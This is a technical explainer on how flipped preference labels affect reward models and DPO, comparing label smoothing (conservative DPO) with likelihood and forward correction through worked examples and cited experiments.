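# Label smoothing and loss correction for reward models trained on noisy comparisons

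## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what flipped labels do to them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for responses people would like more. Developers of chat assistants train reward models on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the response an annotator preferred. They then train a language model to produce responses that earn high rewards, using the reward model in place of the annotators. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

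Some comparisons in the dataset record the worse response as the better one, for example because an annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button. Label smoothing and loss correction change the training loss to try to limit the damage from these flipped labels without having to find them. Most of these changes alter the size of the learned rewards. It is harder to establish whether they also make the reward model's predictions more accurate or the resulting assistant better, and the answer depends on how flipped labels affect the ordinary loss.

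### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

The ordinary loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical basis for reward models. Each response has a reward r, and a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

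Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2.20 gives 0.90. Adding a constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability. Doubling both keeps their order but changes the probability, so the reward scale (the overall size of reward differences) determines how confident the predictions are.

Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded labels most likely. Write z for the margin, the reward of the response recorded as preferred minus the reward of the other. The loss on one comparison is then the logistic loss,

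ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)),

and its slope is −σ(−z). Each comparison therefore pushes its own margin upwards with strength σ(−z), its gradient weight. At a margin of 3 the weight is 0.05, at zero it is 0.5, and at −3 it is 0.95. Comparisons that the model already orders as recorded hardly count any more, while those that it orders the other way pull at nearly full strength. With clean labels that is a sensible way to spend effort. But suppose the model has correctly learned that A is much better than B, and a flipped label now arrives with B on top. Its margin is strongly negative, so the wrong label gets close to the largest weight the loss can give.

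### From rewards to a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, to maximize its average reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Because this policy depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, halving every reward has the same effect on it as doubling β.

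Their method, DPO, rearranges the solution to express the reward as β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison share the prompt, so this term cancels in the margin. The logistic loss can therefore train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The gradient weight is again σ(−z), with the scaled log-ratio as the reward.

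Any change to the logistic loss therefore applies in both settings, and much of the research on noisy labels uses DPO because it takes less compute. But DPO ties the reward to the policy from the first step, so developers can't inspect or rescale the reward before training a policy on it, as they can with an explicit reward model.

### The random-flip model

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use the standard description of label noise. Annotation first yields a clean label. Then, with a fixed probability ε below one half, the dataset records its reverse. This ε is the flip rate. If clean labels favor A with probability p, recorded labels favor A with probability

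q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), or equivalently q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Even clean labels are random in this account, because Bradley–Terry gives the lower-reward response a real chance of winning. People differ, and close calls go either way. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 synthetic labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model went against the order of the true rewards. None of those was a flip in the sense used here, which is an error added on top of this randomness. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) already distinguished the two in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, on the ground that human error does not fade to zero even when one option is obviously better. A random answer is right half the time, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

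Suppose clean labels for some kind of comparison favor A nine times in ten, so the true margin is 2.20, and the flip rate is 0.2. Of 100 clean labels, 90 favor A and 10 favor B. Flips move 18 of the 90 to B and 2 of the 10 to A, which leaves 74 labels for A and 26 for B. Of the 26 labels for B, 18 are errors and 8 are genuine minority judgments.

Given many such labels, the logistic loss is minimized at σ(margin) = 0.74, where the upward and downward pushes on the margin cancel. The resulting margin, log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, still ranks A above B but is less than half the true margin. The 0.74 is perfectly calibrated to the recorded labels, meaning that predicted probability matches observed frequency, but it is 16 points below the probability that error-free annotators would choose A.

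The same flip rate does not shrink every margin in the same proportion:

| Clean probability | True margin | Recorded frequency at ε = 0.2 | Learned margin | Share of true margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 | 29% |

When 20% of labels are flipped, the learned margin cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strong the true preference is. Flips shrink the margins of clear preferences far more than those of weak ones, so multiplying all margins by the same constant afterwards cannot undo the effect.

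Flipped labels preserve the order of responses in every row of the table because each kind of comparison has its own margin. They can change the order when some responses are compared only indirectly. Suppose A and B are equally good, and both score 4.39 above C. Annotators compare A directly with C, but they compare B only with D, which scores halfway between B and C, and then D with C. At ε = 0.2, the margin between A and C shrinks to 1.34, while the B–D and D–C margins shrink to 1.05 each and add up to 2.09. The model therefore ranks B well above A, and would still do so if A were slightly better than B.

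### Agreement figures and what they measure

Nobody observes the flip rate of a real dataset, but developers publish agreement rates, which give a sense of its scale. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers about 63% of the time. Anthropic had chosen those workers for the quality of their writing and did not filter them on agreement. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that the OpenAI labelers who produced its training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had labeled none of that data agreed 77.3% of the time.

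Annotators can disagree because labels were flipped or because their preferences differ, so the shortfall in agreement does not give the error rate. Two annotators who independently label the pair from the running example agree with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or 62%. Agreement would also be 62% if no one ever made a mistake and people simply split 74 to 26 over the two responses. Agreement depends on the recorded frequency q, and many combinations of p and ε produce the same q. It can therefore give only an upper bound on the flip rate. If OpenAI's labelers flip independently and at one common rate, 72.6% agreement means that rate is at most roughly 16%, and it could be that high only if the labelers never differed in taste.

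Annotators who disagree probably do differ in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and found that annotators disagreed on 39% and 24% of the pairs, respectively. When they sorted samples of these cases by hand, more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a prompt open to several readings. The disagreements closest to flipped labels involved mistakes in a response, which one annotator may have missed or weighed differently. These were 14% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

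Summarization looks different, perhaps because annotators can check a summary against its source. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time after discussing a case. Some of that rise may be deference between colleagues, but discussion does not usually change people's tastes that readily, so a fair part of the original disagreement probably came from researchers overlooking something.

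The same person may judge the same pair differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases. They were more consistent where they had first called one response much better (74%) than slightly better (59%). In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which Bradley–Terry can represent. They distinguish this from answers with no preference behind them and answers that depend on presentation order or wording. The random-flip model doesn't describe either of these last two kinds well, because it assumes there is a correct label to flip.

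Direct estimates of the noise rate vary. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 39%. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same dataset and found that the models' average margin contradicted the label in about 25% of the training pairs. Those pairs include honest minority choices as well as flipped labels, so the 25% is no cleaner a measure of ε than the 39%. A flip rate of 0.2 is only a plausible round number to use in an example.

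### Averaging and memorizing

The harm done by a given flip rate depends on how many labels bear on the same judgment. The margin of 1.05 assumed many labels, all contributing to one shared estimate. In this averaging regime the errors largely cancel, but more comparisons are needed. Flips multiply the signal by 1 − 2ε, so the number of comparisons needed to detect it grows with 1/(1 − 2ε)². At ε = 0.2, this is about 2.8 times as many as without flips.

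At the other extreme, every pair has one label and the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately. Since σ(−z) never reaches zero, the margins keep growing throughout training. In the running example, the model ends up giving 74% of the pairs a very large margin in the right direction and 26% a very large margin in the wrong one. Because it has memorized the flipped labels, it also gets the order of those 26% wrong.

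*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates both regimes with a small problem. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a reward of 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, so the fitted margin between them is about right. They compare options 1 and 3 only once. Option 3 wins that comparison with probability 0.27, in which case the fitted margin goes to minus infinity and a policy that maximizes the fitted reward picks a worthless option. This failure can happen without any flipped labels, and a flip rate of 0.2 would make it more likely, raising the probability from 0.27 to 0.36.

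Real reward models partly memorize individual labels and partly pool evidence from similar comparisons. OpenAI's summarization project usually collected one label per comparison, which makes memorizing easier, but a network shares its parameters across all pairs, so it also learns from similar ones. Developers also limit memorization by stopping training early. Anthropic typically trained its reward models for a single pass over the data, and OpenAI found that its own tended to overfit after the first pass.

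Results from experiments with added flips are mostly consistent with averaging. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained explicit reward models on HH-RLHF after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average margin fell steadily, halving at a swap rate of 16% for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 33% for Gemma-2-2B (two billion). Averaging alone would halve a typical margin at a swap rate of about 25%. Accuracy barely changed at first; swapping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half the training labels with random ones, which is close to a flip rate of 25%, lowered an explicit reward model's average RewardBench score from 0.843 to 0.757.

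Policies trained directly on comparisons show a similar pattern. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) flipped up to half the labels when training Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and two related losses. Test accuracy held up at moderate flip rates when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example were far apart, but fell at lower flip rates when they were close together.

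All of these experiments swap labels evenly across the data, but real errors may not be spread that way. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) keeps the two-step model, in which a Bradley–Terry choice is made and then possibly flipped, but lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair. Wu's results suggest that it matters a good deal which pairs are flipped. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

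Wang and colleagues found signs in a single dataset that reward models sometimes memorize their training labels and sometimes don't. Their ten reward models contradicted the labels of some pairs they had trained on, so they had not memorized those labels. But when the team trained a reward model only on the tenth of the data with the largest margins, the training loss quickly dropped to zero while the loss on held-out comparisons rose.

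## Label smoothing: the same soft target for every comparison

A flexible model trained with the logistic loss can become nearly certain of every label in its training data, including the flipped ones. The ordinary loss trains the model towards a probability of 1 that the recorded winner is better. Label smoothing lowers this target to 1 − α, where α is a single assumed flip rate, for example 0.1, that developers choose for the whole dataset.

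### A constant penalty on the margin

The smoothed loss is a weighted average of the loss on the recorded label and the loss on its reverse:

L(z) = (1 − α)ℓ(z) + αℓ(−z).

The reverse label costs exactly z more than the recorded one. This follows from 1 + exp(z) = exp(z)(1 + exp(−z)), because taking logarithms gives ℓ(−z) = z + ℓ(z). Substituting this into the loss leaves

L(z) = ℓ(z) + αz.

Label smoothing keeps the logistic loss and adds a penalty of α for each unit of margin in favor of the recorded winner. The gradient weight becomes σ(−z) − α, which is the ordinary weight minus a constant. It reaches zero at a margin of log((1 − α)/α), where the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1 − α. This margin is 2.94 for α = 0.05, 2.20 for α = 0.1 and 1.39 for α = 0.2. Above it, the weight is negative and training pushes the margin back down.

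Smoothing subtracts the same amount from every weight, so it does not single out suspicious comparisons. At α = 0.2, the weight of a flipped label with a margin of −3 drops from 0.95 to 0.75, and the weight of a comparison with a margin of zero drops from 0.5 to 0.3. Smoothing therefore raises the flipped label's weight from 1.9 to 2.5 times that of the zero-margin comparison.

### Effect on the learned margins

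When every pair has one label and the model can fit each pair separately, smoothing stops all the margins at the cap. In the running example, with α = 0.2, 74% of the pairs end up at +1.39 in favor of A and 26% at −1.39. The model still orders those 26% incorrectly, but it gives the wrong response a probability of 80% instead of nearly 100%. Because all the margins have the same size, a response that 99% of error-free annotators would choose gets the same lead as one that 60% would choose.

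How much the cap protects a policy depends on how strongly the policy responds to rewards. In Zhu and colleagues' example, where one unlucky comparison gives a worthless option an infinite lead, smoothing reduces the lead to 1.39, but a policy that simply maximizes the fitted reward still picks that option. A KL penalty makes the size of the lead matter. In DPO, the margin is β times a difference in log-probability ratios, so when a pair reaches the cap, its odds have changed by a factor of ((1 − α)/α)^(1/β). At α = 0.2, that factor is 16 if β is 0.5 and about a million if β is 0.1. A limit of a million is loose, but ordinary DPO sets no limit at all for a pair with a single label.

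With many labels for the same pair, smoothing works differently. If a fraction q of the labels favor A, the smoothed loss is lowest where

σ(margin) = (1 − α)q + α(1 − q).

This is the formula for random flips, with α in place of the flip rate and q in place of the clean probability. On average, smoothing therefore has the same effect as flipping a further fraction α of the labels. In the running example, flips lowered A's share from 0.90 to 0.74. Smoothing at α = 0.2 lowers the prediction from 0.74 to 0.644 and the margin from 1.05 to 0.59. The flips and smoothing together have the same effect as a single flip rate of 0.32.

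The table gives the margins for preferences of different strengths when the flip rate is 0.2.

| Clean probability | True margin | Learned margin, no smoothing | Learned margin, α = 0.2 | Margin divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 1.67 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.59 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.74 | 1.83 |

The last column hardly varies because flips already keep every margin below 1.39, and smoothing shrinks margins in that range by a nearly constant factor. Dividing all rewards by about 1.75 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying the KL coefficient β by 1.75. So when labels are plentiful and already this noisy, smoothing an explicit reward model adds little beyond the effect of a larger β.

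Label smoothing does more damage when the labels are clean. On error-free labels, smoothing at α = 0.2 shrinks margins exactly as a flip rate of 0.2 does, so clear preferences lose far more of their margin than weak ones. Smoothing can also change the ranking, as flips can. In the earlier example of two equally good responses, A and B, annotators compare A with C directly but B with C only through D. The smoothed model ranks B well above A, even though every label is correct.

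### From image classifiers to conservative DPO

Label smoothing predates language-model alignment. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) traces it to the Inception image classifier, where it cut the top-1 error rate on the ImageNet test from 23.1% to 22.8%. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation then adopted it. Müller and colleagues attribute its benefits to reducing over-confidence, since a network trained towards a probability of 1 becomes more confident in its answers than its accuracy justifies. Their explanation does not involve flipped labels.

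Their definition spreads α evenly over all the classes, including the correct one. With two classes, the target for the correct class is 1 − α/2, so α = 0.1 corresponds to an assumed label error rate of 0.05 for comparisons.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. They compared smoothing with temperature scaling, which multiplies all of a trained network's logits (its scores before conversion to probabilities) by one constant.

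| Task | Ordinary training | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 images | 0.150 | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet images | 0.071 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.019 |

Smoothing greatly improved calibration in all three tasks, but rescaling the ordinary network's outputs after training did slightly better each time, so the improvement did not require a different loss. The effect of smoothing on translation quality is harder to explain by scale. Smoothing raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, and the ordinary network did not reach the same score at any temperature. Yet at every temperature, the ordinary network gave the correct words a better average log-probability than the smoothed network did.

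Müller and colleagues also found a drawback that may matter for reward models. They trained one network to imitate another's outputs, a procedure called distillation. On a task with handwritten digits, a teacher network trained without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. Training the teacher with smoothing lowered its error rate to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%, because the teacher had lost information about which wrong answers each image resembled. A reward model's outputs are also used to train another model, so the result is a reason for caution. The parallel is loose, because a comparison has only one wrong answer. Smoothing can instead erase information about how strongly people prefer the right answer, which happens when a model memorizes its labels and gives every pair the same margin.

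Eric Mitchell, one of the creators of DPO, applied the smoothed loss to DPO in a 2023 note. This variant is called conservative DPO, or cDPO, and training libraries soon offered it. A 2024 version of *DPO Trainer*, the DPO manual page for Hugging Face's TRL library, described cDPO as a variant for labels that are wrong with some probability. Users turned it on with the label_smoothing setting, which ranged from 0 to 0.5 and was 0 by default. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.loss.dpo* contains the same two-term loss, also with smoothing set to 0 by default.

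In 2024, TRL already used the label_smoothing setting for two losses, cDPO and robust DPO. Robust DPO is an unbiased correction that enlarges margins, whereas smoothing shrinks them. By August 2026, the Hugging Face page no longer mentioned cDPO and described label_smoothing only as a parameter of robust DPO and another method, EXO. If a paper reports "label smoothing of 0.1" in DPO without naming the loss, it may therefore be referring to either of two losses with nearly opposite effects.

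### Tests on reward models

Much of the evidence on smoothing comes from policies trained with conservative DPO. There is less evidence on explicit reward models, and the results are mixed.

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robots with reward models learned from comparisons of short clips of behavior. The annotator was a program that knew the true reward. In the label smoothing test, it always identified the better clip but reported the other one 10% of the time. They replaced the labels 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, which corresponds to α = 0.05, half the actual flip rate. They tried this on one walking task, with 500 comparisons and five runs, and measured the true reward the robot earned. They called the gains marginal in one place and the method "not effective" in another.

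They describe these soft labels as following Christiano and colleagues, who used a likelihood correction rather than label smoothing. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into the model's predicted probability and left the labels unchanged.

A test on one task with one value of α supports only limited conclusions. But the experimenters knew the flip rate and could measure the policy against the true reward, both of which are rare in this literature. Smoothing also had a fair chance to help, because overfitting is a real risk with only 500 comparisons.

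Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the more favorable results in *GRAM*. GRAM is a generative reward model, a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and then predicts the token A or B to indicate which response is better. The margin is the difference between the two tokens' logits, and the paper derives the same linear penalty for it. The team first trained the model to write pairs of responses, without any preference labels, and then trained it with α = 0.1 on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They added no flips, so the only noise was what was already in the collection.

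They compared two kinds of smoothing on a three-billion-parameter model. One moves probability only between the tokens A and B, as in the formula above. They call the other "vanilla". The plain model in the table skips the first stage of training. The Unified-Feedback test uses 1,000 held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data, while RewardBench has about 3,000 from elsewhere.

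| Model and smoothing | Accuracy on Unified-Feedback (%) | Accuracy on RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM, none | 68.4 | 82.1 |
| GRAM, vanilla | 69.1 | 82.5 |
| GRAM, A and B only | 70.6 | 83.6 |
| Plain generative model, none | 65.3 | 78.8 |
| Plain generative model, vanilla | 66.2 | 79.0 |
| Plain generative model, A and B only | 66.7 | 80.2 |

With test sets of this size, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points on Unified-Feedback and 0.7 on RewardBench. The gains from vanilla smoothing are at most 0.9 points and could easily be due to chance. In an eight-billion-parameter version of the plain model, vanilla smoothing raised accuracy by 1.1 points on Unified-Feedback and 0.7 on RewardBench but lowered it by 0.8 on a third test, HHH-Alignment. The gains from smoothing only A and B are also small but probably real, because they are larger (1.4 to 2.2 points) and appear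 for both models on both tests.

The paper doesn't define the vanilla version. In language modeling, the term usually means spreading α over the whole vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for these models. If the team did that, the losing token received less than a millionth of the target probability, and the margin between A and B was capped at about 14 instead of 2.20. Vanilla smoothing would then have left the margin almost unconstrained, and its weaker results would suggest that smoothing helps by capping the margin.

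Wang and colleagues also used their reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 judged the responses. The policy's initial win rate against a baseline system was 4.6%. Training with the plain eight-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 6.8%, while training with the smoothed version raised it to 8.8%. The team standardized the rewards by their recent mean and variance before using them to train the policy, so the difference can't be due to the overall reward scale. This single result is encouraging but hard to explain, because the smoothing was the vanilla kind, which had barely changed the reward model's accuracy. The win rates also come without error bars.

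### Why it can help without correcting the labels

Smoothing can improve a reward model that overfits, without identifying which labels are flipped. Suppose the pair in the running example has three labels. All three agree 42% of the time, usually on A but occasionally on B. The ordinary loss then pushes the margin towards infinity, although the true margin is 2.20. Smoothing at α = 0.2 stops the margin at 1.39 in favour of whichever response the labels chose, which is a much better estimate when they agree on A and much less harmful when they agree on B. When the labels split two to one for A, smoothing reduces the margin from 0.69 to 0.41, which makes the estimate slightly worse, but the large errors it prevents when the labels agree easily outweigh this.

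In a neural network, the benefit can extend to other pairs. Fitting a wrong label with high confidence changes parameters that the network also uses to score other responses. Smoothing limits these changes because, once the margin reaches the cap, increasing it further no longer lowers the loss. Early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) have a similar effect. All three are forms of regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Regularization can help when labels are wrong or when there are few of them, and Müller and colleagues found that smoothing reduced over-confidence on standard datasets without added noise.

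As labels accumulate, the risk of overfitting falls, and a noise-corrected estimate should approach the margin that error-free labels would give. With a million labels for the pair in the running example, the smoothed estimate instead settles at 0.59, which is further from the error-free margin of 2.20 than the ordinary loss's estimate of 1.05.

Setting α to the flip rate gives the right target for a label picked at random from the whole dataset, but not for a label for a particular pair. If 20% of labels are wrong, a recorded winner picked at random has an 80% chance of being the true one, which matches a target of 0.8. But of the 74 labels for A in the running example, 72 are correct, or 97%, and of the 26 for B, only 8 are correct, or 31%. A uniform target of 0.8 is too low for the first group and much too high for the second. With the right target for each group, the average prediction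 for A would be 0.90, the clean probability. But those targets depend on how strong the preference is, which is what the model is supposed to learn, so methods that set soft labels pair by pair have to estimate it.

The results for GRAM also fit regularization better than correction. Accuracy peaked at an α of about 0.01 on Unified-Feedback and 0.1 on RewardBench, and fell at higher values on both. If smoothing worked by matching the flip rate, the same α should have been best on both tests, because the flip rate is a property of the training data. A regularizer could reasonably help more on unfamiliar data such as RewardBench. The differences in accuracy are small, so this is only weak evidence.

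Correcting for label noise with the same formula would require a negative α. To turn a recorded frequency of 0.74 back into a clean probability of 0.90, α would have to be −1/3. The target for the recorded winner would then be 4/3, which is further from one half than the original label of 1, and the term that penalizes a large margin would reward it instead.

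## Likelihood correction: building the flip rate into the predicted probability

Likelihood correction applies the assumed flip rate to the prediction, whereas label smoothing applies it to the label. The reward model still predicts what an error-free annotator would choose, but the loss converts this into a prediction of what the dataset will record, including flips, before comparing it with the unchanged label.

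### The corrected loss

The dataset can record a response as the winner in two ways. Either the annotator prefers it and no flip occurs, which has probability (1 − α)σ(z), or the annotator prefers the other response and the label flips, which has probability α(1 − σ(z)). Adding the two gives the corrected prediction, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

L(z) = −log(α + (1 − 2α)σ(z)).

With a flip rate of α = 0.2, the corrected prediction stays between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever the reward margin. Even when the model's uncorrected probability that A is better is close to 1, the corrected probability that the label favors B is about 0.2.

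When a fraction q of many labels favors A, the loss is lowest where the corrected prediction equals q, or

σ(margin) = (q − α) / (1 − 2α).

In the running example, this is (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.90, so the model learns the clean margin, 2.20. The correction recovers the clean margin for preferences of any strength, so it can also repair a ranking. In the earlier example, flips made the ordinary loss rank B well above A, although the two are equally good. The corrected loss puts both 4.39 above C.

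All this requires α to equal the actual flip rate. The table lists the learned margins for other assumed rates when the actual rate is 0.2.

| Clean probability | True margin | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 3.89 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 1.88 | 4.60 | infinite |

Underestimating the flip rate still improves on no correction. Overestimating it is more dangerous, because the margin has no finite optimum once q reaches 1 − α, which happens first for the clearest preferences.

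### How it treats labels the model contradicts

The gradient weight of the corrected loss is

(1 − 2α)σ(z)σ(−z) / (α + (1 − 2α)σ(z)).

| Margin | Logistic loss | Smoothing, α = 0.2 | Correction, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

The corrected loss almost ignores a label that strongly contradicts the model, and Bayes' rule explains why. Given the model's current margin, the probability that a recorded label is correct is

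ρ = (1 − α)σ(z) / (α + (1 − 2α)σ(z)),

and the gradient weight equals ρ − σ(z). At a margin of −4, ρ is only 0.07, so the loss treats the label as almost certainly a flip.

In smoothing, the weight is (1 − α) − σ(z), and the target 1 − α is the same for every comparison. Correction replaces that target with ρ, which depends on the margin. At the true margin in the running example, ρ is 0.97 for labels that favor A and 0.31 for labels that favor B. These are the actual shares of correct labels in the two groups, which uniform smoothing could not match. The correction matches them using a single assumed flip rate, although it treats every pair as equally likely to have its label flipped.

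The corrected loss resists outliers, but it is not convex, so training can settle in a poor local minimum. It is not convex because the weight falls off on both sides of a peak, which is at a margin of −0.69 when α = 0.2. Suppose a reward model has one parameter, θ, which multiplies a single feature of the response. In ten correctly labeled comparisons the recorded winner leads by 1 on this feature, and in an eleventh, flipped comparison it trails by 20. The right θ is positive, but minimizing the logistic loss gives −0.05 because the one flipped label outweighs the other ten. The corrected loss is far lower for large positive θ than for any negative θ, but it also has a local minimum at −0.06. Training that starts from zero ends up there, and it has to start above about 0.14 to reach a positive θ.

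Starting from a model trained with the ordinary loss would fail in this example. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, start a related method from an ordinary DPO fit. They warn that when flips depend on the features of the responses, even a minority of flipped comparisons can point that fit in the wrong direction, and their method then stays near that fit. DPO starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin is zero. At that point the corrected and smoothed losses have the same gradient, which is 0.6 times the ordinary one at α = 0.2. All three losses therefore first move the policy in the same direction, and their directions differ only as the margins grow.

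### Why smoothing moves the scale the other way

Chowdhury and colleagues derive conservative DPO, the smoothed version, from the corrected likelihood. The step uses Jensen's inequality. Because −log is a convex function, its value at an average of two numbers is never more than the average of its values at those numbers:

−log((1 − α)σ(z) + ασ(−z)) ≤ −(1 − α)log σ(z) − α log σ(−z).

The left side is the corrected loss and the right side is the smoothed loss, so smoothing minimizes an upper bound on the corrected loss. Both losses are 0.69 at a margin of zero. At α = 0.2 and a margin of 4, however, the corrected loss is 0.24 and the smoothed loss is 0.82. The bound is therefore loose at the large margins that the correction needs to undo the effect of flips.

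Smoothing in effect flips the recorded labels a second time, which shrinks the margin to 0.59 in the running example. Correction applies the flip rate to the model's clean prediction σ(z), so σ(z) must be more extreme than the recorded frequency for the result to match it. With the same α and data, the margin grows to 2.20, almost four times the smoothed margin.

The correction also increases margins by different factors. For clean probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.99, it multiplies the ordinary margins by 1.7, 2.1 and 3.4. The factor is largest for clear preferences because label noise had shrunk their margins most, so no single KL coefficient could have the same effect.

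Chowdhury and colleagues criticize both the smoothed loss and the corrected likelihood as biased, because neither averages to the clean loss over random flips. They propose an unbiased correction that does. With enough labels and the right α, however, the corrected likelihood, unlike the smoothed loss, has its minimum in the right place despite this bias.

### Memorization remains possible

The corrected loss is guaranteed to have the correct minimum only when each judgment has many labels. With one label per pair and a flexible model, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the model can still memorize every flipped label. Label smoothing at least caps each margin.

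Correction can even make extreme estimates more common. Suppose the pair in the running example has ten labels. About half the time, eight or more favor A. The recorded frequency is then at least 1 − α, and the corrected loss pushes the margin to infinity. The ordinary loss does so only when all ten favor A, which happens about 5% of the time. The low weight on contradicted labels helps only if the model has already learned the right order from other comparisons.

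*Label Noise* (2023) proposes a lower bound on the training loss to limit this kind of overfitting in classifiers. The bound is based on the minimum average loss that noisy labels impose. If 20% of labels are flips, even a model that assigns probability 1 to every clean label has an average corrected loss of 0.50 on fresh data. A model that memorizes its training labels can reach a training loss of 0.22, so a training loss below 0.50 is a sign of memorization. For a reward model the right bound would be higher, 0.57 in the running example, because genuine disagreement also makes labels unpredictable.

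### From misclassified data to reward models

The idea predates reward models. In 1988 the statistician J. B. Copas published a version of logistic regression for binary outcomes that are sometimes recorded wrongly. In 2013 Crowd-BT, a method for ranking items from crowdsourced comparisons, combined the Bradley–Terry model with a separate reliability for each annotator. In the notation used here, each annotator has their own α, so the data must record who labeled each comparison. At a margin of zero, a comparison from an annotator with a flip rate of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.45, and one from an annotator with a rate of 0.4 gets 0.1. An annotator with a rate of 0.5 has no influence, and above 0.5 the loss treats their labels as reversed.

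Christiano and colleagues brought the correction into deep reinforcement learning from comparisons. They assumed that the human answers "uniformly at random" 10% of the time, which makes the predicted probability 0.9σ(z) + 0.05, the corrected prediction with α = 0.05. Lee and colleagues used the same α for label smoothing instead. When the model contradicts a label at a margin of −4, Christiano and colleagues' loss gives the comparison a weight of 0.24, while label smoothing gives it 0.93. The small gains Lee and colleagues found with label smoothing are therefore no evidence about the original correction.

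There is little other evidence about the correction. Christiano and colleagues list it among several changes that helped in early experiments, but their ablation study, which removed parts of the method one at a time, did not remove this one. The study also used synthetic labels without errors, so it could not have shown how well the correction handles flips. They also normalized the learned rewards to a constant standard deviation before training the policy. This removed any effect on the overall reward scale, so the correction could have affected the policy only by changing the order or relative spacing of the rewards.

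In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended the method to any number of classes and named it forward correction. It multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by a matrix of the probabilities that each true class is recorded as each possible class. For comparisons with a single flip rate, this is a two-by-two matrix with 1 − α on the diagonal. They proved that, for a sufficiently expressive network, the corrected loss on the noisy distribution has the same minimizer as the ordinary loss on the clean one. In their experiments on image and text classification, forward correction did better than the unbiased "backward" correction.

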